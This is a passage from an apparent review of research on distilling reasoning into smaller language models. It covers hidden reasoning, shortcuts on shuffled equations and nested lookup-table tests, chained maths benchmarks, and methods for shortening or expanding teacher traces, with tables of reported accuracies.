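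The paper also includes a smaller student with 1.7 billion parameters, taught by a model with 8 billion. With 30% to 70% of the teacher's reasoning hidden, the student was 30 to 40 points more accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter model using its own written reasoning, on both familiar and harder graphs, and the student wrote fewer tokens. So some of the gains carry over to a smaller model, at least when it still writes part of the reasoning.

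Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, are more pessimistic about hard mathematics. They distilled reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into a 7-billion-parameter student and compared three ways of shortening it. When they cut off the student's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, it compensated by writing more afterwards, which cancelled much of the saving. Removing the reasoning gradually during training, as Deng and colleagues did, gave little benefit. Heddaya and colleagues attribute this to the length and variety of the reasoning in competition problems. Long multiplication follows the same pattern every time, so a model can gradually learn to leave out its steps, but two competition problems may have almost no steps in common.

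The most efficient shortened target was the solution that the teacher writes out after its reasoning. Students trained on it still had some written steps to learn from, as did those that wrote 300-token solutions to GSM8k.

### Minus signs and shuffled equations

A fall in accuracy on harder problems isn't enough to tell what rule a model has learned. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) investigated the learned rule using short chains of equations modulo 23, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, where the model must give c immediately. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems of one to five steps, without a teacher, and never had it write out its steps.

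When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model solved every new problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though it had never trained on problems that long. Activation patching showed that each result formed at the end of its equation and fed into the next one in later layers. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by limiting how many tokens back the model could attend. Each equation takes six tokens. With a limit of six, the model failed completely, but its accuracy recovered quickly once it could attend to part of the previous equation.

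They then trained a model on the same problems with the equations in random order. Its accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%, even when the test equations were in the right order. Accuracy depended most on where the variables appeared in subtractions. The table gives accuracy on five-step problems with the equations in the right order, by the number of equations that subtract a variable (such as b = 3 − a).

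| Equations that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model chains the numbers without working out each variable. In the first example, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is right. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, then a is 8, b is −5 and c is −1, or 22 modulo 23. Chaining the numbers gives 9 or 15, depending on the sign the model puts before the 3, and both are wrong. By contrast, the accuracy of the model trained on ordered equations hardly changed on seven-step problems as the number of variables it had to subtract varied.

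Chaining often fails on the training problems too, so it isn't quite the same kind of shortcut as the planted cues in Wu and colleagues' data. A quarter of the equations after the first subtract a variable, so about two-thirds of the five-step training problems contain at least one such equation. Despite these frequent counterexamples, the model didn't learn a better rule. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with more data and other models. In Wu and colleagues' parity experiments, by contrast, a few counterexamples were enough for the model to learn a better rule if training lasted long enough. This may be because the right rule for shuffled equations is much harder to carry out in a single pass, since the model has to find which equation defines each variable before it can calculate anything.

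Fixed order is therefore the training condition that produced reliable unwritten reasoning, but it may only hide the problem. In ordered problems, the variable each equation needs always comes from the equation just before it, so the model can ignore variable names. This method works exactly on ordered problems but would probably fail on shuffled ones.

Lin and colleagues also gave three-step problems to large models from 2024 and told them to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable, while shuffling the equations had much less effect. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without these subtractions than on three-step problems with them. This pattern resembles the small model's after training on shuffled equations, which is some evidence that the large models chain numbers too. But Lin and colleagues could not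 examine GPT-4o's internal computations, and subtracting a variable may simply make a problem harder to solve in one pass.

### Facts learned in the wrong position

Unwritten reasoning about facts also depends on details of the training data. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer GPT-2 on artificial facts and on questions that combine two of them. A real equivalent would be working out which country the Eiffel Tower is in from the facts that it is in Paris and that Paris is in France. Some facts appeared in training only on their own, not in two-step questions.

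After long training, the model could use such a fact as the first step of a new question but consistently failed when the fact was the second step. Ye and colleagues then took facts that did appear in two-step questions and removed only the questions in which they came second. The model still used these facts correctly as the first step of new questions but failed when they were the second step. By analogy, a student could know that Paris is in France and answer correctly when a question starts from that fact, but be unable to use it after working out that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

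One likely reason is that the second step happens in later layers, which can't look up a fact stored only in earlier ones. A model that writes "Paris" before continuing avoids the problem, because its next pass starts again from the first layer.

Reading the intermediate state would not have revealed the failure. Using the logit lens, Ye and colleagues could recover the middle item (Paris, in the example) 92.1% of the time when the model had only memorised its training questions and could hardly answer new ones. The figure rose only to 98.8% once the model could answer new combinations of familiar facts.

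## Tests that chain and nest learned operations

Ye and colleagues' model had learned facts that it could not use as the second step of a question. Compositional tests check for this kind of failure. Tang and Yang (2026) used them in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* to find out what student models learn from their teachers. The students readily learned a new way to combine familiar operations, but they learned new facts poorly when trained with the usual loss.

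These students write out every step and are the same size as their teachers, so their reasoning paths are no shorter than their teachers'. But Tang and Yang controlled exactly which abilities each teacher had. When a student fails, they can tell whether its teacher had the missing ability.

### Random tables, chains and trees

Each "fact" in the study is a lookup table that gives one output digit for each of the 100 pairs of input digits. The outputs are random, so a model can't work out a missing entry from the others. A table combines two four-digit numbers one position at a time. Table 1, for example, turns 1234 and 5678 into 8495, because it gives 8 for the pair (1, 5), 4 for (2, 6), 9 for (3, 7) and 5 for (4, 8). The prompt names the tables but doesn't include their entries, so the model must have learned them in training.

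Tang and Yang build longer problems in two ways. With ∘₁ for table 1 and so on, the three-step versions are

chain: ((a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c) ∘₃ d

tree: (a ∘₁ b) ∘₃ (c ∘₂ d)

Each step of a chain uses the result just before it. In a tree, the model must set aside the result of a ∘₁ b, work out c ∘₂ d, and then return to the earlier result. The main tests have seven steps. In one pair of examples, the same eight numbers and seven tables give 9196 as a chain and 3761 as a tree.

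### What the teachers knew and what the students learned

Tang and Yang first trained four language models, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, on 20 tables and on chains that used them. The 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, then solved every seven-step chain but only 1.8% of trees. They made three specialised teachers from this starting student. The fact teacher learned five new tables, the tree teacher learned to evaluate trees that used the original 20, and the third learned both.

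Each teacher then trained fresh copies of the starting student by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and the loss compares the two models' probabilities at every token. The fact teacher's students trained on chains that included the new tables, and the tree teacher's students on trees. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B. The test trees had shapes that were absent from both the teacher's and the student's training.

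| Model | One lookup in a new table | Trees with new shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Fact teacher | 100 | 0.6 |
| Fact teacher's student, reverse KL | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| Fact teacher's student, forward KL | 54.1 | 0.5 |
| Tree teacher | 0.0 | 100 |
| Tree teacher's student, reverse KL | 0.1 | 76.8 |
| Tree teacher's student, forward KL | 0.1 | 76.4 |

Averaged over all four models, the tree teacher's reverse-KL students solved 79.1% of the new trees, while the fact teacher's reverse-KL students got 13.1% of the new lookups right. The third teacher's students, which practised on trees that included the new tables, also learned to evaluate trees but could not reliably recall the new tables.

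The students learned more about the new tables than the paper's title implies. An answer counts as correct only if all four digits are right. If errors at the four positions were independent, a score of 10.9% would mean the student got about 57% of the digits right, compared with 10% by guessing. A chain of seven new lookups requires 28 correct digits, which helps explain why accuracy on those chains averaged 0.5%.

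Tang and Yang attribute the advantage of forward KL to the way reverse KL weights errors by the student's own probabilities. The gradients show how this works. If p_v and q_v are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, and z_v is the student's logit, then

forward KL: ∂L/∂z_v = q_v − p_v

reverse KL: ∂L/∂z_v = q_v · [ log(q_v / p_v) − KL(q ‖ p) ]

Suppose the teacher is almost certain of the right digit and gives each of the other nine a probability of 0.0001. A student gives the right digit 0.001 and one wrong digit 0.99. The gradient on the right digit is about −1.0 with forward KL but −0.016 with reverse KL, so reverse KL raises its score about 60 times more slowly. But if the student gives all ten digits equal probability, the gradients are similar (−0.90 and −0.83). The explanation therefore works best when the student gives the right answer very little probability. Tang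 and Yang also report that students spread their probability across several digits for the new tables, so the explanation may be incomplete.

Some mixtures of the two losses did better than either loss alone. One mixture, ToDi, chooses the balance separately for each token. It reached 64.3% on new lookups with the fact teacher and 86.4% on new trees with the tree teacher.

The results on real questions were less clear. Tang and Yang trained one teacher on 809 questions about events in 2026 and another on competition mathematics, then distilled each into a Qwen3-4B student with reverse KL. The knowledge teacher scored 84.6% on the factual questions, but its student's score fell slightly, from 11.3% to 9.6%. The mathematics teacher scored 43.8% on 201 held-out problems, and its student's score rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems. These results agree with the table experiments, but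 the mathematics student closed only about a quarter of the gap to its teacher.

### Wrong values and wrong order

The written steps show two different failures. One of the fact teacher's students, trained with reverse KL, worked through a chain of new lookups in the right order and carried each result forward correctly, but it looked up wrong values, such as 0135 instead of 8135.

Another of the fact teacher's students, trained with forward KL, attempted a tree that used only the original tables. It looked up every value correctly but worked from left to right, ignoring the nesting. It combined the first two numbers and then combined the result with 3754, but it should have combined 3754 with 0476 first.

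A smaller tree, (8 − 3) − (6 − 2), shows how this changes the answer. The operation here is subtraction modulo 10, which is easier to check by hand than a random table.

| Step | Correct order | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 5 − 6 = 9 |
| 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 9 − 2 = 7 |

Every subtraction is correct (5 − 6 is −1, or 9 modulo 10), but the answers are 1 and 7. Working from left to right takes as many steps, but it is simpler because the student never has to store one result while it computes another.

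Adding digits in pairs is exact because both orders of addition give the same answer. Regrouping gives wrong answers with subtraction and nearly all random tables, a failure that a test using only sums could not have revealed.

The left-to-right student uses a simpler procedure because of a gap in its training. It and its teacher both started from a student that had trained only on chains, where working from left to right is always correct, and neither was taught to handle nesting. Since the teacher could not evaluate trees either, this case does not show distillation replacing a teacher's method with a simpler one.

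The tree teacher's students are a better test of whether distillation produces shortcuts, because their teacher did have the skill. They mostly learned it and could apply it to new shapes. They had some advantages, since they were as large as their teacher, started from the same weights and already knew every table they needed. The trees they trained on also ruled out the left-to-right rule. The students still made mistakes, on about a quarter of the new trees for Qwen3-4B, and Tang and Yang don't report whether these came from working left to right.

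Tang and Yang also measured how distillation changed the weights. In Qwen3-4B, learning new tables changed the last quarter of the layers most, while learning trees changed the first half most. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated in direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.02, where 1 would mean the same direction. This fits with the two failures occurring separately. But any two unrelated tasks might produce unrelated changes, and Tang and Yang did not ablate the layers to test their function.

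### Chained maths problems

Researchers have built similar tests from ordinary maths problems by using the answer to one problem as a number in the next. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, did this with pairs of GSM8k problems. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns live in Scotland, and the answer is 6. In the second, that number is the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Zack's locker is four times as big as Peter's, and the problem is to find the size of Timothy's, which is twice as big as Zack's. The answer is 48 cubic inches.

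If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second when they appear alone, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues measure the difference:

gap = S_pairs − S₁ × S₂

Hosseini and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model from each of four families. The cheap models did about as well or slightly worse on single problems, but their gaps were 2 to 12 times as large. The researchers mention distillation as one possible reason cheap models had improved on single problems, but do not establish which models were distilled.

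Two studies used longer chains. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model that is not known to be distilled, on GSM8k problems. *R-Horizon* (2025) tested 25 reasoning models on harder problems, including the distilled model R1-Qwen-7B. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists R1-Qwen-7B as a student of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

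All figures in the table are percentages. The expected accuracy is the single-problem accuracy raised to the power of the number of problems in the chain. MATH500, like AIME 2025, is a set of competition problems.

| Model | Problems | Single problem | Chain length | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct | GSM8k | 82.8 | 2 | 68.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct | GSM8k | 82.8 | 5 | 38.9 | 3.6 |
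| R1-Qwen-7B (student) | MATH500 | 93.6 | 8 | 58.9 | 11.8 |
| R1-Qwen-7B (student) | AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 2 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (its teacher) | AIME 2025 | 87.3 | 5 | 50.7 | 24.6 |

Changing a number in a problem can make it harder. The calculation here does not account for this, so the expected figures are somewhat optimistic. Hosseini and colleagues accounted for it by testing the altered problems separately.

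R1-Qwen-7B did much worse on chains than its single-problem accuracy would suggest, and it failed completely on chains of 16 MATH500 problems. But DeepSeek-R1 also fell well short of its expected accuracy, so R1-Qwen-7B's drop alone isn't evidence that distillation caused it. A comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same chains would help separate the effects of distillation and size.

The errors don't point to a particular shortcut either. According to *R-Horizon*, most of the growth in errors came from mistakes within individual problems, and models often stopped before the last problem. Mistakes in passing an answer to the next problem were less common. In Hosseini and colleagues' problem pairs, models often overlooked details such as "per month" when a second problem was present.

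The models' training seems to explain part of the weakness, as with the student that had never practised trees. *R-Horizon* describes two ways of training R1-Qwen-7B further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Training on single problems raised its MATH500 accuracy from 93.6% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy on chains of eight from 11.8% to 8.4%. Training on chains of four raised its accuracy on chains of eight to 50.6%. Motwani and colleagues also found that training on chains helped more when they tested pairs of GSM8k problems. Training on single problems raised accuracy from 35.1% to 39.4%, while training on gradually longer chains, up to five problems, raised it to 58.5%.

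Large models have the same difficulty with other kinds of composition. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed 72% of the two-step questions whose steps it could do separately, and the 405-billion-parameter version failed 39%. Even DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, failed 31%. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), small models that failed typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

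### Cues in the written working

Training on written steps can make composition much easier. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and two-step questions. It could combine facts in patterns absent from its training questions if it had learned to write the intermediate state, but not if it had learned from final answers alone.

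But a model that writes every step can still take its final answer from a cue. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* by planting cues in the written steps, much as Wu and colleagues did in images. They trained small six-layer transformers on correct written steps without a teacher model, so this is not a distillation study.

Two models had to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps give 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7. One model wrote all its working in a single text and could read all of it at every step. The other, called a recursive model, started a separate text for each inner expression and passed only the result back to the outer one.

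For one of the cues, the expressions had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is itself a long expression with value z. Yang and colleagues chose Y in training so that the final answer always equalled z:

Y = (z − z⁴) mod 10

If z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so Y is 2 and the answer is 1 + 2 = 3. A model that has access to all the working can skip the final addition and copy the 3 from earlier in the text. In the test, Y no longer depends on z. If z is 3 and Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies z answers 3. The recursive model has no access to z at the last step and can't work it out from z⁴, because other values, such as 7, give the same result.

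They tested six cues, each on 300 altered expressions. The last column shows how often the full-text model gave the answer the cue predicted. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Cue in the working | Recursive model | Full-text model | Gap | Full-text answers matching the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an inner expression | 87.3 | 7.0 | 80.3 | 92.7 |
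| Number inside a hidden helper step | 86.0 | 0.3 | 85.7 | 99.3 |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 95.7 | 10.3 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 99.7 | 1.0 | 98.7 | 79.7 |
| Sum of the positions of results equal to 0 | 97.0 | 14.7 | 82.3 | 69.7 |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.0 | 90.3 |

The full-text model scored at least 99.7% on ordinary test expressions for every cue, so it had learned to do well when the cue was reliable. For the inner-expression cue, its wrong answers usually equalled the true value of z, so it had probably evaluated Z correctly. Someone checking those steps could find correct working followed by a wrong final answer.

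Yang and colleagues also prove a result about when this must happen. Let x be all the text so far, Π(x) the part that the recursive model would see, and f a rule that gives the right next token for every training text. If f has a shorter description than any rule that reads only Π(x) and also fits the training data, then for at least one training text

f(Π(x)) ≠ f(x)

The model solves a subproblem correctly within the full working but gets it wrong when given the subproblem alone. Otherwise f could serve as a rule that uses only Π(x), which contradicts the assumption that all such rules are longer. The proof doesn't show how often training produces a shorter rule of this kind.

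In these experiments, the cue matched the answer in every training example. Wu and colleagues' students never learned the hard parity task under the same condition. Yang and colleagues also excluded designs in which the recursive model could see the cue or work it out, and so could learn the same shortcut. Hiding text therefore helps only if the hidden text includes the misleading part, and a developer may not know in advance whether it does.

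The full-text model also failed even without planted cues when the working became longer. On expressions that needed 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit of 595 tokens, it was right 24.5% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the recursive model. These errors alone don't show that the full-text model used a shortcut, because it also had to handle text positions it had never encountered in training.

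Larger models also benefit from taking nested problems one level at a time. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested eleven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on nested Python functions. When the models evaluated the whole expression in one call, accuracy was 88% to 100% for a single function but at most 15% for eight nested ones. Giving them one function per call raised accuracy on eight nested functions to between 43% and 99% for eight of the models. The separate calls also gave the models more computation, so the improvement doesn't show that irrelevant text had misled them.

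## Students trained on a stronger model's written reasoning

Many small models learn mathematics by training on a larger model's written reasoning. The larger model writes out its attempts, checks and corrections as it solves a set of problems, and the student learns to predict this text, called a reasoning trace, one token at a time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a series of students that were built on smaller Qwen and Llama models and trained on the output of its DeepSeek-R1 model. The amount of training text varies widely. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes one dataset with 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 problems, and another with 1,000 questions, which was used to train the student s1-32B.

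A trace gives the student far more to learn from than a final answer does, but it may omit necessary steps or include many unnecessary ones. Researchers have therefore studied what students learn from incomplete solutions and how much of a complete solution they need.

### Old exams, new exams and altered problems

DeepSeek-R1's students come close to their teacher on some tests and fall far behind on others. The table gives the percentages of correct answers listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, and its problems are much harder than most MATH-500 problems.

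| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 94.3 | 72.6 |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 93.9 | 69.7 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 92.8 | 55.5 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 83.9 | 28.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter student, R1-Qwen-7B, scores 4.5 points below its teacher on MATH-500 and 24.3 points below it on AIME 2024. A smaller model would probably make more mistakes on hard problems even if it used the same methods, so the larger gap on AIME 2024 doesn't show that the student uses shortcuts.

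DeepSeek released these students shortly before the 2025 AIME, so they can't have trained on its problems. R1-Qwen-7B scored 33.3% on that exam in *R-Horizon*'s tests, 22.2 points below its score on the 2024 exam. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is R1-Qwen-7B trained further with reinforcement learning, scored 69.8% on the 2024 exam and 52.3% on the 2025 one, a slightly smaller drop of 17.5 points. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have helped on both exams. But each exam has only 30 problems, the 2025 problems may be harder, and the scores come from different evaluations.

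A new exam changes the topics, wording and difficulty at once, so a better test for shortcuts would keep a familiar problem and alter one detail. For example, in one MATH-500 problem, Suzanne walks four miles every third day, and the task is to find the fewest miles she can walk in February. She can walk as few as nine times, so the answer is 36. If the task is changed to finding the most miles, she can start on 1 February and walk ten times, so the answer is 40. A student that had learned to associate the story with its usual answer would still give 36.

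To find out whether distillation caused such an error, a researcher would need to give the same altered problems to the teacher, the model the student started from, and a copy of that model trained by reinforcement learning. The tests with chained problems lacked these controls.

### Solutions that leave out steps

Written reasoning can teach a shortcut by skipping the work that produces a result. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) studied this with solutions by human experts. An expert may write that the quadratic formula gives a certain value and leave the reader to check it, a gap that Mendes and colleagues call a didactic shortcut. A student that imitates this text learns to write down a value there without calculating it.

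Mendes and colleagues collected 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, along with solutions from an online mathematics community. Training the model to imitate these solutions directly made it very accurate on the 417 problems but less accurate on new ones than before training. They conclude that the model had learned to reproduce the gaps in the solutions. The same pattern could also arise if the model had memorised answers during five passes through a small dataset.

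Their alternative has two stages. In the first, a frozen copy of the model reads the expert solution and writes a fuller version in its own words, about four times as long. For models that already write long reasoning, the student proposes each token, and the copy that can read the solution accepts it if the copy assigns it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, the copy supplies a different token. This keeps the text close to what the student would normally write.

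The longer solutions introduce a different problem. A model that already has the result can invent a weak argument for it, which Mendes and colleagues call a rationalisation shortcut. Training in the second stage therefore pulls the student towards the copy with the full solution and pushes it slightly away from another copy, the negative reference, which has only a list of numbers and expressions from the solution:

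L = average over x and r of Σ_t [ KL( p_student ‖ p_full ) − γ KL( p_student ‖ p_negative ) ]

Here x is the problem, r is the longer solution, and each distribution is over the next token at position t. The constant γ was 0.1. If training could minimise the loss separately at every token, the student's probability for token v would be

p_student(v) ∝ [ p_full(v) / p_negative(v)^γ ]^(1/(1−γ))

Suppose the next token can either continue the derivation or jump to the result. The copy with the full solution gives these options probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the negative reference gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The student's ideal probabilities are then about 0.67 and 0.33, so the loss makes the jump less likely but still possible.

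The table compares this method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In each pair, the left percentage is average accuracy with one attempt, and the right is the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 / 33.5 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 9.8 / 51.7 |
| GRPO, the 417 problems | 7.7 / 32.8 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 9.0 / 53.3 |
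| GRPO, over 40,000 problems | 7.7 / 27.8 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 12.0 / 41.7 |
| Expanded solutions, contrastive loss | 6.4 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 8.8 / 63.3 |

The contrastive method gave the best results on all three tests when models had 128 attempts at each problem, but with only one attempt it did slightly worse than the untrained model on two of the tests. The student can therefore solve more problems given many attempts without becoming more likely to get the first one right. This is useful if a program can check the answers, but not to someone who asks a question once. Reinforcement learning on the larger dataset improved the first attempt but reduced the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts.

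These results also don't show that avoiding shortcuts caused most of the gain. On BeyondAIME, the untrained model solved 41.0% of the problems in 128 attempts. Training with only the pull towards the full solution raised this to 44.0%, and adding the push away from the negative reference raised it to 46.0%, a further gain of two of the benchmark's 100 problems. Training the student to match the negative reference lowered the score to 38.1%, which does support the idea that jumping between results is harmful.

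Mendes and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, it solved 57% of BeyondAIME problems in 128 attempts after their training, up from 45%. An ordinary Llama model of the same size, which was much weaker at mathematics, didn't improve. When they instead trained a Qwen model on traces from a 235-billion-parameter teacher, it scored higher than with their own method at the 4,096-token limit (55% against 49%) but slightly lower at 512 tokens (15% against 18%). So imitating a much stronger model can work well when the text contains the steps the student needs.

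### Teachers that favour wrong answers

Tang and Yang used on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on solutions it writes itself. But the teacher then has to continue from the student's mistakes, where its preferences may be unreliable.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, measured this by comparing right and wrong solutions that the same student wrote for the same problem. For a solution s, they calculated

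log p_student(s) − log p_teacher(s)

On 22% to 39% of mathematics problems, the wrong solution had a smaller distillation loss than the correct one. Larger teachers reduced this share only slightly. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student, it was 36.3% on one set of problems for an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 34.7% for a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

The measure also depends on how likely the student was to write each solution, and it adds up differences over all the tokens, so the text's length and style affect it. The result therefore doesn't mean that teachers treat the wrong answers as correct. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) also found that stylistic tokens can outweigh mathematical ones in the training signal. A student trained this way could therefore learn more of its teacher's writing style than of its way of solving problems.

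### Rewriting a teacher's traces before training

Long traces make training expensive and teach students to write long answers. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested whether other models could shorten the traces first without losing what the student needs. They had two large teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge, and kept about 283,000 correct traces from each. Two other models then rewrote every trace, keeping the important steps. The rewritten traces averaged 8.6% to 21.0% of the originals' length in characters, depending on the teacher and the rewriting model.

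Griot and colleagues trained four students with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters. The table gives overall accuracy in percent for students trained by updating all their weights. Llama-70B, usually the better of the two rewriting models, shortened the traces.

| Student | Qwen teacher, full traces | Qwen teacher, shortened | gpt-oss teacher, full traces | gpt-oss teacher, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
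| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 57.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 77.6 |

Students trained on full traces had the highest accuracy in every comparison, including those in which Griot and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. The comparisons may understate this advantage, because all students had to finish within 8,192 tokens, and those trained on full traces reached the limit before finishing on up to 15.4% of questions.

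Training on the shorter traces was 2.0 to 7.6 times as fast, and the students generally produced 3 to 19 times fewer tokens when they answered. A developer might reasonably accept a loss of three points for these savings in computation.

To check whether the rewriting mattered, Griot and colleagues also truncated the original Qwen traces to the length of the shortest rewritten ones. Students trained on the truncated traces usually did worse than those trained on rewritten traces, especially the Llama student. The 9-billion-parameter student did about as well with truncated traces as with the shortest rewritten ones, but when all its weights were trained, it wrote about twice as many tokens after training on the truncated traces (a median of 316 against 148). Students therefore tend to learn more from a summary of the whole argument than from an opening section of the same length.

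Removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy the most. The best student trained on answers alone reached 78.1%, compared with 86.2% when trained on full traces. When Griot and colleagues trained all of that student's weights on answers alone, its accuracy fell to 55.0% and it kept writing until it reached the token limit on almost every question.

### Teaching a model to be concise

*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* (He, Wang and Sun, 2026) seemed to find the opposite. In its first results, from March 2026, token use on MATH-500 fell by 57% to 59% and accuracy rose by 9 to 16 percentage points.

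The method from He and colleagues uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the problem with an instruction to solve it concisely, while the student gets the problem alone. As in Kalwar and colleagues' self-distillation, training reduces the reverse KL between the two on solutions the student writes. The student thus learns to write as it would if asked to be brief. Every 50 training steps, the teacher receives the student's current weights, so its concise answers become shorter and give the student a new target. The method doesn't need correct answers, and they trained on about 13,600 competition problems without using the solutions.

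A revised version of the paper scored answers differently, and most of the improvement in accuracy on MATH-500 disappeared. The revised scoring accepts a final answer either after the word "Answer" or in a box, because Qwen3 models use both formats. The table gives accuracy before and after training, with the reduction in tokens in brackets.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
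| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 → 95.7 (57%) | 76.2 → 72.9 (33%) | 70.4 → 58.8 (28%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.0 → 96.3 (56%) | 75.0 → 73.8 (38%) | 69.2 → 62.9 (32%) |
| DeepSeek-R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student | 71.3 → 82.1 (32%) | 33.3 → 39.2 (6%) | 25.0 → 27.1 (7%) |

In the first version, Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 accuracy rose from 70.0% to 86.1%. The revised paper shows that the marking method can produce such a gain. In one comparison, which used a milder instruction to be concise, the model had mostly learned to put its answer where the marking program checked. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 92.8% when the program counted only answers after the word "Answer", but from 93.0% to just 95.2% when it also counted boxed answers.

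Both Qwen models could leave out more than half of their written reasoning on MATH-500 without losing accuracy. But they lost accuracy on both AIME exams, by as much as 11.6 points on AIME 2025. The milder instruction reduced Qwen3-8B's loss on that exam to 4.6 points, with 17.5% fewer tokens.

DeepSeek-R1's student improved on all three tests after training, but most of this gain doesn't seem to require training. Asking the student to be concise raised its accuracy to 80.8% on MATH-500 and to 45.0% on AIME 2024, which is higher than its AIME score after training.

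He and colleagues explain gains in accuracy with a simple model of mistakes. If each token has the same small chance p of introducing an error that ruins the answer, a solution of L tokens is right with probability

A(L) = (1 − p)^L

so a shorter solution is always more likely to be right. The model works quite well for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500. An accuracy of 93.0% with 4,139 tokens implies that shortening solutions to 1,808 tokens should raise accuracy to 96.9%, close to the actual 96.3%. But the same calculation predicts a rise from 69.2% to 77.9% on AIME 2025, where accuracy actually fell to 62.9%. On hard problems, some of the text that training removed must have been preventing or correcting mistakes.

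The direction of the KL divergence also mattered. With forward KL instead of reverse KL, Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 accuracy fell to 5.7%, and it wrote almost 30,000 tokens per answer. Forward KL had worked better for teaching new facts in Tang and Yang's experiments, so neither direction is best for every kind of distillation.

Other research on self-distillation, where the teacher has more information than the student but no more ability, is also less optimistic than the first results. *OPSD Compresses What RLVR Teaches* reports that accuracy gains shrink, and sometimes become losses, when models write long reasoning before answering. It suggests that the teacher can identify unnecessary text in a long solution more easily than it can supply better steps. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes a collapse in reasoning as a recurring problem with self-distillation.

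### When shorter traces are enough

With the corrected scores, the two studies conflict much less. He and colleagues shortened reasoning by about half on problems their Qwen models already solved more than 90% of the time. Griot and colleagues shortened it by 79% to 91% and tested students on a much wider range of questions. Both found that accuracy can fall when a model writes less, and He and colleagues' results suggest this depends heavily on how hard the problem is.

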